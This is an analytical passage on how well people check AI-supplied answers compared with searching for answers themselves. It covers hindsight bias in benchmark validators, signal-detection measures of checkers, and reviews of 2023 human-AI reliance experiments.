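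Benchmark builders often also use validators to remove questions that are too easy. The LiveBrowseComp team gave each new question to three people and dropped it if any of them solved it within 30 minutes. Those three people's results can't be used to measure the solve rate, because none of them solved any of the remaining questions in that time. The team used separate annotators for the timed comparison. The filter can also miss questions that some people could solve in that time. If one person in five could solve a question within 30 minutes, it would still pass the filter about half the time.

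Validators may answer a question wrongly because the question itself is flawed. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) had experts mark which items in several test sets were unambiguous and ready to use. The experts passed 212 of 220 surgery items but only 222 of 319 items from a medical set. The researchers had selected the medical questions adversarially, and searching for questions that AI models get wrong may also turn up badly written ones. Lee and colleagues checked whether model answers that differed from the key were valid alternatives, and validators' wrong answers deserve the same check.

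### Validators who have already seen the answer

People who have read an answer find it hard to tell what they would have thought without it, an effect psychologists call *hindsight bias*. This can affect validators if a builder tries to save time by showing them the official answer and explanation and asking whether they agree, instead of collecting independent answers.

In the standard demonstration, from 1975, students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and then estimated the probability of each of four outcomes (Fischhoff 2003, *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of the original paper). One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence saying which outcome had really happened. Each of these groups was given a different outcome, so three of the four got false information.

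Students who saw only the passage put the chance of a British victory at 34 per cent and a Gurkha victory at 21 per cent. Those who read that the British had won put the chance of a British victory at 57 per cent, and those who read that the Gurkhas had won put the chance of a Gurkha victory at 38 per cent. In all 24 such comparisons across the events, students who were told an outcome rated it as more likely than those who were not, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The passage said that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who believed the British had won also rated this statement as more relevant, at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 among those who believed the Gurkhas had won.

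The effect appeared whether the reported outcome was true or false. If the same thing happens with test questions, validators will tend to agree with wrong official answers too, and find the explanations for them more convincing than they should.

Suppose that 90 of 100 answers in a key are right, and that validators who see the key agree with 95 per cent of the right answers and 70 per cent of the wrong ones. Agreement then raises the chance that an answer is right from 90 per cent to only 92 per cent. Now suppose validators answer short-answer questions without seeing the key. They find the right answer only 30 per cent of the time, but when the key is wrong, they give the same wrong answer just 2 per cent of the time. A match then raises the chance that the key's answer is right from 90 per cent to over 99 per cent.

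The advantage is smaller on two-option questions, because a validator who gets the question wrong will always agree with a wrong key. If validators are right 65 per cent of the time, a match raises the chance that the key is correct to about 94 per cent. Independent answers are also weaker evidence when validators and question writers are prone to the same mistake, as Anna and a careless writer might be with the postal rule.

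Asking validators to set the answer aside may not help. In a second experiment, Fischhoff gave students an outcome and told them to answer as they would have without knowing it, but they overestimated what they would have known. In a third, people overestimated what others who hadn't been given the outcome had known. Question writers therefore have good reason not to rely on their own sense of how hard a question is.

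Later evidence is mixed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public record of replication attempts, lists one successful replication, from 2021, and two failed ones, from 2024 and 2025. In the successful one, Chen and colleagues repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a fairly large effect of 0.6 standard deviations. There is also evidence that people can correct for knowing the outcome. In an experiment reported in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people who knew the outcome gave it a probability of 59 per cent on average, then lowered this to 49 per cent when asked to judge as if they did not know it. That was about the average for all the foresight judgments in the experiment.

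The bias may therefore be easier to undo than the 1975 results suggest, but even a validator who corrects for it perfectly hasn't shown that they could have found the answer.

Showing the answer does less harm when validators have something definite to check. The LiveBrowseComp verifiers received the question, the answer and a list of web pages linking the two, and opened each page to see whether it supported the claim. The team also ran four AI models eight times each on every question, and the verifiers tested whether any of the models' other answers fitted all the clues. Three verifiers did this separately and a fourth cross-checked their results. A page that doesn't support its clue, or a rival answer that fits, can disqualify a question even if the official answer sounds plausible. The explanation of a contract-law answer gives a lay validator much less to test, so the builder should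 record the validator's own answer before revealing the official one.

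## Scoring checking and answering on one scale

Suppose a researcher gives the same four-option questions to two groups. One group searches for the answers and chooses the right option 40 per cent of the time. The other receives an answer to each question and correctly accepts or rejects it 74 per cent of the time. The two scores measure different things, so they don't show that checking is nearly twice as accurate as answering.

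Someone who guesses will score 25 per cent on average when choosing among four options and 50 per cent when deciding whether to accept or reject one. A person who knows the answers to a fifth of the questions and guesses the rest will therefore average 40 per cent on the four-option task and 60 per cent on the accept-or-reject task, with the same knowledge.

Ben can also do much better than a coin toss without knowing anything. If 75 per cent of the supplied answers are right, he scores 75 per cent by accepting them all. That score is the deferral baseline, and his 74 per cent is slightly below it. The same 74 per cent would be impressive if only half the supplied answers were right, and poor if 95 per cent were.

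Accuracy is still the usual measure. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people follow AI advice when they should. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 reported how often people followed wrong advice, and only 8 reported how often they rejected right advice. The wider literature probably reports these two errors even less often, because the review excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement with the AI, or changes of mind.

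### Two acceptance rates

To find out whether checkers can tell right answers from wrong ones, a researcher needs to compare the share of right answers they accept with the share of wrong answers they accept. If checkers accept 85 per cent of the right answers and 60 per cent of the wrong ones, the difference is 25 points. The difference is zero for someone who accepts everything or accepts 70 per cent of answers at random, however accurate the supplier is.

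The difference is easy to calculate and explain, but it depends partly on how readily people accept answers. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, separates this readiness from the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) applied the theory to people looking for faults in AI outputs in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*.

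In this theory, each supplied answer leaves Ben with a stronger or weaker impression that it is right. Right answers make a stronger impression on average, but the two kinds overlap a lot, and the wrong answer about the printing press made quite a strong impression on him. He accepts an answer when the impression passes a threshold. *D-prime* is the distance between the average impressions that right and wrong answers make, in standard deviations. If Ben lowers his threshold, he accepts more answers of both kinds, but d-prime stays the same.

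The formula is:

d-prime = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. For the checkers above, d-prime is 1.036 − 0.253, or 0.78. A d-prime of 0 means a checker can't tell right answers from wrong ones at all. A checker with a d-prime of 2 and no bias towards accepting or rejecting would accept 84 per cent of right answers and 16 per cent of wrong ones.

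A second quantity, the *criterion* or c, measures readiness to accept. It is minus half the sum of the same two z values, which is −0.64 here. A negative value means the checkers lean towards accepting.

The three made-up checkers below all have a d-prime of 0.78 and differ only in their thresholds.

| Checker | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference | Correct verdicts if 75% of supplied answers are right |
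| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No leaning | 65% | 35% | 30 points | 65% |
| Leans towards accepting | 85% | 60% | 25 points | 74% |
| Leans strongly towards accepting | 95% | 81% | 14 points | 76% |

The most accurate of the three checkers catches only 19 per cent of the wrong answers, while the least accurate catches 65 per cent. A training course that raised checkers' accuracy from 65 to 76 per cent might have taught them only to accept answers more often.

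The d-prime formula assumes that the impressions follow two bell curves of equal width, and when they don't, d-prime can change with the threshold too. It also has no finite value for a checker who accepts every right answer, because z(100%) is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses a common correction, which adds a half to the number of acceptances and one to the number of answers. Someone who accepts all 15 right answers then counts as accepting 15.5 out of 16, or 97 per cent. With so few answers, the correction changes the result a lot, so one person's d-prime is only a rough estimate.

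People can also be too reluctant to accept a supplied answer. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed ten datasets published between 2019 and 2024, covering tasks such as making medical diagnoses and judging whether headlines were true. The AI advice was right 77 per cent of the time and mostly came from specialised classifiers, not chatbots. When people disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 34 per cent of the time when it was right and 20 per cent of the time when it was wrong. Those averages correspond to a d-prime of only about 0.4 and a criterion of about 0.6, which is a strong leaning towards rejection.

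In these disagreements, the AI was right more often than the person was. Based on Berger and colleagues' figures, people ended up right in about 52 per cent of disagreements and would have been right in about 62 per cent if they had always switched to the AI's answer. However, these acceptance rates aren't comparable with Ben's, because they leave out every case where the person already agreed with the AI, while Ben's count all the answers he accepts, including those he would have given anyway.

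### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A test has 400 four-option questions, and people who answer unaided with search get 40 per cent right. Other people check supplied answers, 75 per cent of which are right. Like the middle checker in the table, they accept 85 per cent of the right answers and 60 per cent of the wrong ones.

| | Supplied answer right | Supplied answer wrong | Total |
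| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted | 255 | 60 | 315 |
| Rejected | 45 | 40 | 85 |
| Total | 300 | 100 | 400 |

The checkers give the correct verdict on 295 questions (255 + 40), or 73.75 per cent. Of the answers they accept, 81 per cent are right, and so are 53 per cent of those they reject. Ben's rejection lowers the chance that an answer is right from 75 to 53 per cent, but the answer is still slightly more likely to be right than wrong, so his rejection isn't a good reason to discard it.

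These scores can't be compared with the searchers' 40 per cent, because a verdict on a supplied answer doesn't answer the question. To make the comparison, the checkers must also choose an option. Those who rejected a right answer will now choose a wrong one. If those who rejected a wrong answer then find the right one half the time, which is better than the one in three expected from guessing among the remaining options, the checkers finish with 275 right answers, or 68.75 per cent. Of these, 255 come from accepting a right answer and 20 from replacing a wrong one.

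The checkers scored far higher than the 40 per cent from searching alone, but lower than the 75 per cent they would have got by accepting every supplied answer. They corrected 20 of the supplier's wrong answers and changed 45 right ones to wrong ones.

Checking improves on deferring only if people correct more answers than they spoil. With these acceptance rates, checking is the best of the three policies only when between 31 and 57 per cent of the supplied answers are right. Above that range, people would do better to defer, and below it they would do better to ignore the supplier and search.

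When a question has two options, final accuracy equals verdict accuracy. A score of 73.75 per cent would still be slightly lower than the score from always accepting the supplied answer. Recchia and colleagues found a similar gap, with checkers scoring 73 to 74 per cent using a model that was right 75 per cent of the time.

### When the supplier improves

Now suppose a better model supplies the answers and 95 per cent are right, while the checkers' acceptance rates stay the same. They accept 323 of the 380 right answers and reject 57. They accept 12 of the 20 wrong answers and reject 8.

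Their verdicts are now 82.75 per cent accurate, 9 points higher than before, although they are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. About 88 per cent of their rejections (57 of 65) are mistaken. If they again find the right answer half the time after rejecting a wrong one, 81.75 per cent of their final answers are right. Deferring would get 95 per cent right, so the gap has grown from about 6 points to about 13.

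The checkers would have to accept about 99 per cent of the right answers, while still rejecting 40 per cent of the wrong ones, to match the deferral baseline at this level. That requires a d-prime of about 2 instead of 0.78. As models improve, checkers therefore need to get much better at telling right answers from wrong ones to avoid making the answers worse.

Recchia and colleagues point out that people can beat the baseline without evaluating the model's arguments, by answering the questions they know and deferring to the model on the rest. If people know a fifth of the answers, and the model is equally accurate on the questions they know and those they don't, this strategy scores 80 per cent with a model that is 75 per cent accurate. With a model that is 95 per cent accurate, it scores 96 per cent. The advantage over always deferring falls from 5 points to 1, and it disappears once the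 model correctly answers every question its checkers can.

Lowering the threshold for acceptance would make the checkers more accurate overall, but they would catch fewer errors. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) shows how the best threshold depends on d-prime, how common each kind of case is, and how good or bad each possible outcome is. For a checker with a d-prime of 0.78 who treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, the best threshold gives about 76 per cent correct verdicts when 75 per cent of the supplied answers are right. When 95 per cent are right, the same checker would be most accurate by accepting nearly every answer, rejecting only about 4 in every 10,000 wrong ones.

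The best threshold changes if accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one. If it does 19 times as much harm and 5 per cent of the supplied answers are wrong, wrong answers matter as much in total as right ones (5 × 19 = 95), and the checker should not lean towards accepting or rejecting. Someone who employs checkers to catch dangerous errors should decide how much harm each kind of mistake does and weight the checkers' scores accordingly.

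In practice, acceptance rates probably won't stay the same as errors become rarer. People tend to miss targets more often when they are rare, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*, and Ben's targets are the wrong answers. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports this pattern among people labelling data. In one experiment, they missed more than half of the targets when targets made up 10 per cent of the items, and combining more people's judgments didn't lower that miss rate.

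Suppose the prevalence effect makes our checkers as accepting as the most accepting ones in the earlier table, who accept 95 per cent of right answers and 81 per cent of wrong ones. When 95 per cent of the supplied answers are right, the accuracy of their verdicts rises from 82.75 per cent to about 91 per cent, but they catch only 4 of the 20 errors instead of 8. A developer who watched only accuracy would think the checking had improved.

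Rejections can still be useful for deciding which answers an expert should read. With the original acceptance rates, the 65 rejected answers include 8 errors, whereas 65 answers picked at random would include about 3. An expert who read only the rejected answers would miss the 12 errors that the checkers accepted.

### The minimum design for a fair test

A fair comparison of checking and answering needs at least six things:

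- **The same questions.** Both groups finish by choosing an option, with a best guess if they are unsure. The checkers also record whether they accept the supplied answer.
- **A search-only group.** These people do Anna's task.
- **A supplied-answer group with search.** If only one group can search, the study can't separate the effect of searching from the effect of seeing an answer.
- **A deferral baseline.** This needs no participants, because the researcher only has to score the supplied answers on the same questions.
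- **Equal time.** Time spent reading the rationale counts towards the checkers' limit.
- **Results split by whether the supplied answer was right.** The researcher splits the searchers' results in the same way, even though they never saw the supplied answers.

The last requirement matters because questions that a model gets wrong may also be harder for people. In the worked example, when the supplied answer is wrong, the checkers end up with the right answer only 20 per cent of the time. Compared with the searchers' overall score of 40 per cent, the wrong answers seem to have lowered the checkers' score by 20 points. But if the searchers score only 30 per cent on those same questions, the real drop is 10 points. A study with separate groups measures over-reliance by comparing their scores on these questions.

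Many researchers get this comparison from one group by asking people to answer before they see the advice, as in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. That shows who changed their mind, but the participants aren't doing Ben's task, because he sees the answer before forming his own. A separate search-only group avoids this problem. To keep differences in ability from distorting the result, researchers can give each person some questions to answer and others to check, and swap the two sets for half of the participants.

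Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, show how much the baseline and the split can change the interpretation of a result. They tested lay people on 122 questions that GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, was relatively unsure about. People got 28.4 per cent right without help and 38.3 per cent right when shown the model's two most likely answers with short explanations, a gain of about 10 points. But the model alone scored 37.7 per cent, less than one question below the assisted score.

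Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on the questions the model got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the smaller gain could easily have been due to chance. Xu and colleagues concluded that people improved mainly by adopting correct suggestions, not by overriding wrong ones. Seeing two candidate answers is a somewhat different task from Ben's, but for either task, reporting only the gain over unaided people would be misleading.

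A test also needs enough wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues used 48 questions, and the model got 12 of them wrong. With a model that is right 95 per cent of the time, a researcher would need about 240 questions to get 12 wrong answers. The researcher could use fewer questions by choosing them so that half of the supplied answers are wrong. This measures the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers about equally well, and the researcher can then calculate the expected accuracy for any other mix.

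That calculation assumes that people would accept the same shares of right and wrong answers with the other mix. They probably wouldn't, because of the prevalence effect and the bias towards a usually correct model that worries Recchia and colleagues. A half-and-half test therefore measures how well checkers tell right answers from wrong ones when errors are common, but it may overstate the share of errors they would catch with a model that is nearly always right. If the budget allows, the researcher should run at least some of the test with the mix that checkers will meet in practice, and tell participants truthfully how often the supplier is right.

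## Comparing people who search with people who are given an answer

In 2023, four teams of researchers gave the same questions to people who worked from sources and to people who had an AI's answer. Their experiments come close to comparing Anna with Ben, but the AI answers came from GPT-3.5 or Microsoft's search chatbot of that year, both much weaker than current models.

### True-or-false claims

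In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowdworkers to decide whether claims were true or false. The claims came from the FoolMeTwice collection, whose writers used Wikipedia to compose claims meant to fool other people. One true claim is that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. The researchers picked 200 claims, half of them true, and left out any that a reader could verify from a single sentence. Each participant judged 20 claims with no time limit.

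There were five groups of 16 people, and each group saw different material:

- the claim alone
- the claim and ten paragraphs from Wikipedia, about 1,900 words in all, which a retrieval program had ranked as the most relevant
- the claim and a short explanation by ChatGPT, which gave a verdict and reasons for it
- the claim and two explanations by ChatGPT, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false
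- the claim, the ten paragraphs and the single explanation

ChatGPT wrote its explanations from the same ten paragraphs, so people who read only the explanations relied on the same evidence indirectly.

People who saw only the claim were right 59 per cent of the time. Those with the paragraphs were right 73 per cent of the time and those with the explanation 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. But the explanation group took 1.01 minutes per claim, 40 per cent of the 2.53 minutes the paragraphs group took.

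The result is less impressive next to the deferral baseline, which is the score someone would get by accepting every ChatGPT verdict unread. That score is 78 per cent on the 200 claims, about four points higher than the score of the people who considered the verdicts.

Unlike Anna, the paragraphs group didn't do their own searching, because a program had already done it. This saved them time, but for 18.5 per cent of the claims, the ten paragraphs lacked some of the necessary evidence, which a person with a search engine might have found. Their 73 per cent is therefore only a rough guide to how well searchers would do.

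### Where the time saving comes from

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, found a similar time saving in a spring 2023 experiment with a real search engine. Participants imagined that they ran a delivery business and chose which of two SUVs had more cargo space relative to its length. Some used a search engine that returned links, and others used a tool built on GPT-3.5 that replied in sentences. Each choice took the search group 3.4 minutes on average and the GPT-3.5 group 1.6 minutes.

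People in the search group typically looked up one vehicle at a time and worked out the ratios themselves. Many people using GPT-3.5 asked the whole question at once. The GPT-3.5 group also enjoyed the experience more, rating it 4.4 out of 5, compared with 3.1 in the search group.

An AI answer doesn't always save time, though. In *I’m Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. They chose questions that most lay people couldn't answer from memory and that popular search engines didn't answer directly. One group had no AI. The other three saw an answer with links, written by Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023. In two of those three groups, the researchers had added expressions of doubt to some of the answers. Everyone could use any other source.

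The group without AI took 1.57 minutes per question, and the group with plain AI answers took 2.13. People in the slower group reported doing their own internet search on only 19 per cent of questions, compared with 93 per cent in the group without AI, so the extra time didn't come from more searching. They had an answer to read and links to consider, and they had to rate their confidence in the AI, which may have added a little time. Kim and colleagues caution that their timings are less reliable than laboratory timings would be.

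The amount of evidence people read seems to explain most of the difference in time. In Si and colleagues' experiment, the group with both the paragraphs and the explanation took 2.7 minutes per claim, slightly longer than the group with the paragraphs alone. The explanation saved time only when people didn't also have the paragraphs to read. A supplied answer therefore probably won't make paid lay checkers much faster if they are also expected to look at sources.

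### When the supplied answer is wrong

The table shows that an average over all questions combines two very different results. In Spatharioti and colleagues' study, "AI right" covers the first four choices, on which GPT-3.5 was mostly reliable. "AI wrong" is the fifth choice, which was the same for everyone and included a Toyota 4Runner. The task asked for cargo space with the rear seats folded down, but GPT-3.5 tended to give the 4Runner's space with the seats up.

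| Study | What people had | Accuracy, AI right | Accuracy, AI wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Si and colleagues | Claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Si and colleagues | Ten paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| Si and colleagues | ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Kim and colleagues | No AI, mostly web search | 78% | 65% |
| Kim and colleagues | AI answer with links | 89% | 33% |
| Spatharioti and colleagues | Search engine | 92% | 93% |
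| Spatharioti and colleagues | GPT-3.5 tool | 95% | 47% |

In all three experiments, people given a wrong AI answer did much worse than people who answered the same questions from sources. In two of them, they did far worse than a coin toss. This is over-reliance as defined earlier, because the comparison group shows that people would have done better without the answer.

Without the comparison group, we would also overstate the harm done by wrong explanations. In Si and colleagues' experiment, people given an explanation were accurate 87 per cent of the time when it was right but only 35 per cent when it was wrong, a drop of 52 points. But people given the paragraphs also did worse on the claims with wrong explanations, falling from 79 to 54 per cent, so those claims were probably harder for everyone. The harm from a wrong explanation is nearer to 19 points, the difference between 54 and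 35.

The SUV experiment doesn't have this complication, since the search group did as well on the last choice as on the others. Its records also show what each person read. On the last choice, the GPT-3.5 tool gave wrong information to 27 of its 51 users, who all picked the wrong car, and accurate information to the other 24, who all picked the right one. Nobody who received a wrong figure asked about it again. Most of those misled by their only query had copied the question into the tool, while the 11 people who made four or more queries all got accurate figures. People did much better when they used the tool like a search engine, looking up one fact at a time, than when they asked it for the answer.

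People generally didn't notice that anything had gone wrong. Participants in the SUV experiment rated the results from GPT-3.5 and the search engine as equally reliable. In the medical experiment, people given the AI's plain answers were right less often than people without AI, but about as confident in their final answers (4.3 versus 4.2 out of 5).

Si and colleagues asked people to explain their decisions. Those who followed a wrong explanation often wrote that it looked convincing, especially when it quoted Wikipedia, or that they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic. Among those who recognised that an explanation was wrong without having the paragraphs, 41 per cent of the reasons given were that it contradicted itself. One claim, for example, said that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called the claim false, but then said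 that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. A reader can notice this contradiction without knowing anything about Hughes, but the rationale for B in the contract question does not contradict itself.

People who rejected a correct explanation mostly relied on memory or guesswork. For example, one false claim was that inmates at Alcatraz could earn time in a music room. A participant called it true because they thought they remembered it from a tour of the prison.

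### Agreement with an answer nobody showed them

On a yes-or-no question, a person who is right when the AI is wrong must have given the opposite answer. We can therefore work out how often the searchers' answers matched the AI's, which they never saw, and compare that with how often the other group accepted the AI's answers.

In the medical experiment, people without AI gave the same answer as the AI on 78 per cent of the questions the AI got right and 35 per cent of those it got wrong, a gap of 43 points. People who could read the AI's answer agreed with it 89 per cent of the time when it was right and 67 per cent when it was wrong, a gap of 22 points. In Si and colleagues' experiment, the gap was 33 points for people with the paragraphs and 22 for people with the explanation.

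So people who never saw the AI's answers separated the right ones from the wrong ones better than people who were shown them. A developer looking for a model's wrong answers could have lay people answer the same questions independently, then have an expert review the questions where their answers differ from the model's.

The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Si and colleagues had 16 people in each group, so the difference between 33 and 22 points could easily be due to chance. The medical experiment had far more people and found a larger difference, but it used only eight questions, and the AI was wrong on four of them. One or two unusual questions could have changed the result a lot.

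In both experiments, the acceptance rates of people who saw an answer correspond to a d-prime of about 0.75. The invented checkers in the previous section had almost the same d-prime, 0.78, so they were fairly realistic, at least for crowdworkers judging answers from 2023.

### Average accuracy depends on the supplier

Si and colleagues found no difference in average accuracy between people with sources and people with an AI answer, but Kim and colleagues found a large one. People without AI got 74.2 per cent of the medical questions right, and people with the AI's plain answers got 63.9 per cent. (These figures and those in the table are estimates from separate statistical models, so the table's figures don't average exactly to these totals.)

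This is largely because the researchers chose the medical questions so that the AI was wrong on half of them, to get enough wrong answers to study. They warn that the low accuracy may have affected their results. In Si and colleagues' study, ChatGPT was right on 78 per cent of the claims.

We can estimate how often a supplier must be right for its answers to help on average. In Si and colleagues' experiment, people scored 8 points higher with a right explanation than with the paragraphs, and 19 points lower with a wrong one. If these effects stayed the same, explanations would help more than the paragraphs whenever the model was right more than about 70 per cent of the time (19 ÷ 27). In the medical experiment, a right answer raised scores by 11 points and a wrong one lowered them by 32, so the threshold is about 75 per cent.

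If the model were right 95 per cent of the time and the effects stayed the same, people with an AI answer would score about 84 per cent on Si and colleagues' claims, compared with 78 per cent for people with the paragraphs. On the medical questions, people with an AI answer would score about 86 per cent and people without AI about 77. But people who accepted every AI answer would score 95 per cent in both cases. The calculation probably overestimates the scores of people who check the answers, because a better model's remaining mistakes should be harder to spot.

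These thresholds apply only to questions that searchers can usually answer. The Korean participants described earlier found 15 per cent of the answers in half an hour, while GPT-5.5 found 43 per cent. A supplier that is wrong more than half the time could still greatly help people who would otherwise find few of the answers.

"Checking is easier" can mean that people are faster, that they are more accurate, or that they improve on the AI's own answers, and the two experiments show that these don't always occur together. On the true-or-false claims, people with an explanation were faster than those with sources and about equally accurate, but no more accurate than ChatGPT would have been by itself. On the medical questions, people with an AI answer were slower and less accurate than those who searched, but they scored much higher than the 50 per cent they would have got by always agreeing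 with the AI.

Average accuracy had little room to improve in the SUV experiment, because searchers were already right more than nine times in ten. The GPT-3.5 group's three-point lead on the easier choices wasn't statistically significant. For a task like that, the main benefit is the time saved, and the drawback is the occasional wrong answer that nobody notices.

### Adding something to the answer

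All but one of the teams also tried to reduce over-reliance by changing what people saw. Si and colleagues showed one group two opposing explanations with no verdict, so people had to decide which side was better. When ChatGPT's usual explanation would have been wrong, this group was right 56 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for people who saw only that explanation. When the usual explanation would have been right, the group was right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent. Overall, the group did no better than people who were given the paragraphs.

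One reason is that ChatGPT could invent support for either side. For example, one false claim was that Joe Torre ranked third for wins among baseball managers. When ChatGPT argued that the claim was true, it repeated that he ranked third, and when it argued that the claim was false, it correctly said he ranked fifth. A reader with only the two explanations can't tell which number ChatGPT made up.

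Some of the protection probably came from ChatGPT's failure to argue for the wrong side. In several cases, both of its explanations gave the same verdict, and readers used that agreement to decide. Such agreement made up 27 per cent of the reasons people gave for their decisions. Readers wouldn't get this help from a model that can argue well for either side.

Another group saw the paragraphs along with the explanation, so they could check the verdict against the evidence. When the explanation was right, they scored 87 per cent, the same as people who saw only the explanation. When it was wrong, they scored 43 per cent, compared with 35 per cent for people who saw only the explanation and 54 per cent for people who saw only the paragraphs. The groups are too small for either of these differences to be firm. If 78 per cent of the explanations were right, the group's overall score would be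 about 77 per cent, roughly the deferral baseline. They spent 2.7 minutes on each claim.

In two of Kim and colleagues' groups, half of the AI's answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). The first-person hedges raised average accuracy from 63.9 to 72.8 per cent, slightly below the 74.2 per cent average for people with no AI. The impersonal hedges raised accuracy to 67.9 per cent, an increase that could be due to chance.

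The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge was unrelated to whether the answer was right. Hedging helped because half of the answers were wrong, so extra doubt was more likely to do good than harm. Within the first-person group, accuracy on wrong answers was about 8 points higher when they were hedged, and accuracy on right answers was 3 points lower. With a model that is right 95 per cent of the time, the same effects would lower average accuracy by about 2 points. To be useful, hedges would have to appear mostly on wrong answers.

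In a second experiment with 120 people, Spatharioti and colleagues used a signal that did carry some information. Their tool, now running on GPT-3, coloured a number red if the model had given it a probability of 50 per cent or less. On the last choice, where the tool's first reply was often wrong, 26 per cent of people chose correctly without colouring, 53 per cent with red alone, and 58 per cent when the tool also coloured more probable numbers green.

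Most of the improvement came from people who saw a red warning and asked again. But the researchers had given the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one on that choice, so asking again was bound to help. Without those measurements, a model might repeat the same wrong number. The experiment shows that people respond to a specific warning, but it probably overstates how often they would end up with the right answer.

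### Looking things up and reasoning like an expert

Most of these tasks required little or no expertise. Choosing an SUV required four measurements and two divisions. Judging the true-or-false claims required careful reading of Wikipedia. The medical questions were specialized but factual, and people without AI answered most of them correctly in about a minute and a half. None of these tasks requires the kind of reasoning that the contract question does.

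*Unreflected Acceptance* (Krupp, Steinert and colleagues, 2023) came closer to expert reasoning by using four problems from the International Physics Olympiad, a competition for school students. The problems took several steps to solve and required knowledge of topics such as friction, rotation and inelastic collisions. The researchers made sure that a search engine wouldn't find a page with the solution and that ChatGPT couldn't solve the problems directly, though both could give useful hints. Twelve students used Google and 27 used ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5, for 30 minutes. Most were studying physics or a related subject, so they weren't lay people in our sense.

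Both groups scored poorly, with students using Google averaging 1.83 points out of 12 and those using ChatGPT averaging 1.04. Twelve of the 27 ChatGPT users scored zero, compared with one of the 12 Google users. The researchers conceded that the problems may have been too hard.

The students with ChatGPT took 62 per cent of their final answers from it. Asked to rate each reply as good, neutral or bad, they rated 47 per cent as good, while physicists judged about 22 per cent to be correct. Krupp and colleagues report a true-positive rate of 91 per cent for the students' ratings and a false-positive rate of 57 per cent. The students were good at recognising correct replies but also approved many incorrect ones, even in a subject they were studying.

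The queries also differed, much as they did in the SUV experiment. Krupp and colleagues report that students pasted the question unchanged into ChatGPT in 42 per cent of cases, but did so in only 4 per cent of Google queries. Students using Google mostly looked up formulas and other pieces of the problem. Google didn't give them a finished answer, so they had to break the problem down themselves. That may be why they scored higher, although the study can't separate this from the effect of ChatGPT's mistakes.

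The difference in scores is statistically significant, but the researchers recruited the two groups separately instead of assigning students at random. All the ChatGPT users took part in person, while nine of the 12 Google users took part online, where nobody could watch what else they consulted. The ChatGPT users scored slightly higher on a physics test beforehand, so they don't seem to have been weaker students.

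Krupp and colleagues didn't split the final scores by whether ChatGPT was right, and because the problems were chosen to make it fail, there would have been few correct answers to compare with the wrong ones. Their experiment is therefore evidence about how people do with a supplier that is usually wrong on hard reasoning problems. It can't show whether people would do better by searching or by checking when the supplier is usually right, which is now the more common situation.

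The 2026 biology study by Zhang, Knight and colleagues is more recent and used much harder questions. But participants who had language models could write their own requests, while Ben gets a single answer and must accept or reject it. The study compares searching with using AI freely, and someone who can ask a model for help may do better or worse than someone who can only judge an answer it has already written.

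## Searching to test an answer already seen

The experiment by Recchia and colleagues mentioned earlier used a task very close to Ben's. People saw an answer from GPT-4, knew that such answers were usually right, and spent about 20 minutes online checking whether this one was. They ended up more confident in the answer than before they searched, even when it was wrong.

### How the experiment worked

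Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in the UK worked through 48 two-option questions, twelve each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban. The researchers reworded the law and surgery questions and added irrelevant details so that a search wouldn't turn up the originals. Experts verified the answers. GPT-4 was right on nine of the twelve questions in each field.

Most participants had degrees, and a few had worked or studied in medicine or law, so not all of them were lay people on every question. This experience made no significant difference to their results. Participants earned $17.50 per question, or $840 for the full set. The rules allowed them to have someone else do the work, and at least one did.

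Each question had three stages:

1. The participant read the question and set a slider to show how likely each option was to be right.
2. The participant read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and set the slider again. The researchers had explained that these answers were right "most of the time, but not all of the time", without giving a rate.
3. The participant researched the question online, recording the screen and avoiding chatbots, and then set the slider a final time.

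At the second stage, about half of the participants, chosen at random, also received guidance in the form of six questions to research, which GPT-4 had written to help people evaluate its answer. One Lojban item asked for the better translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", and the two options differed only in using *klaku* or *krixa* for "cry". The guidance suggested looking up both words, along with four less important points. An online dictionary defines *krixa* as to cry out or howl, so this question can be checked definitively, unlike Ben's contract question.

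### Accuracy stayed at the deferral baseline

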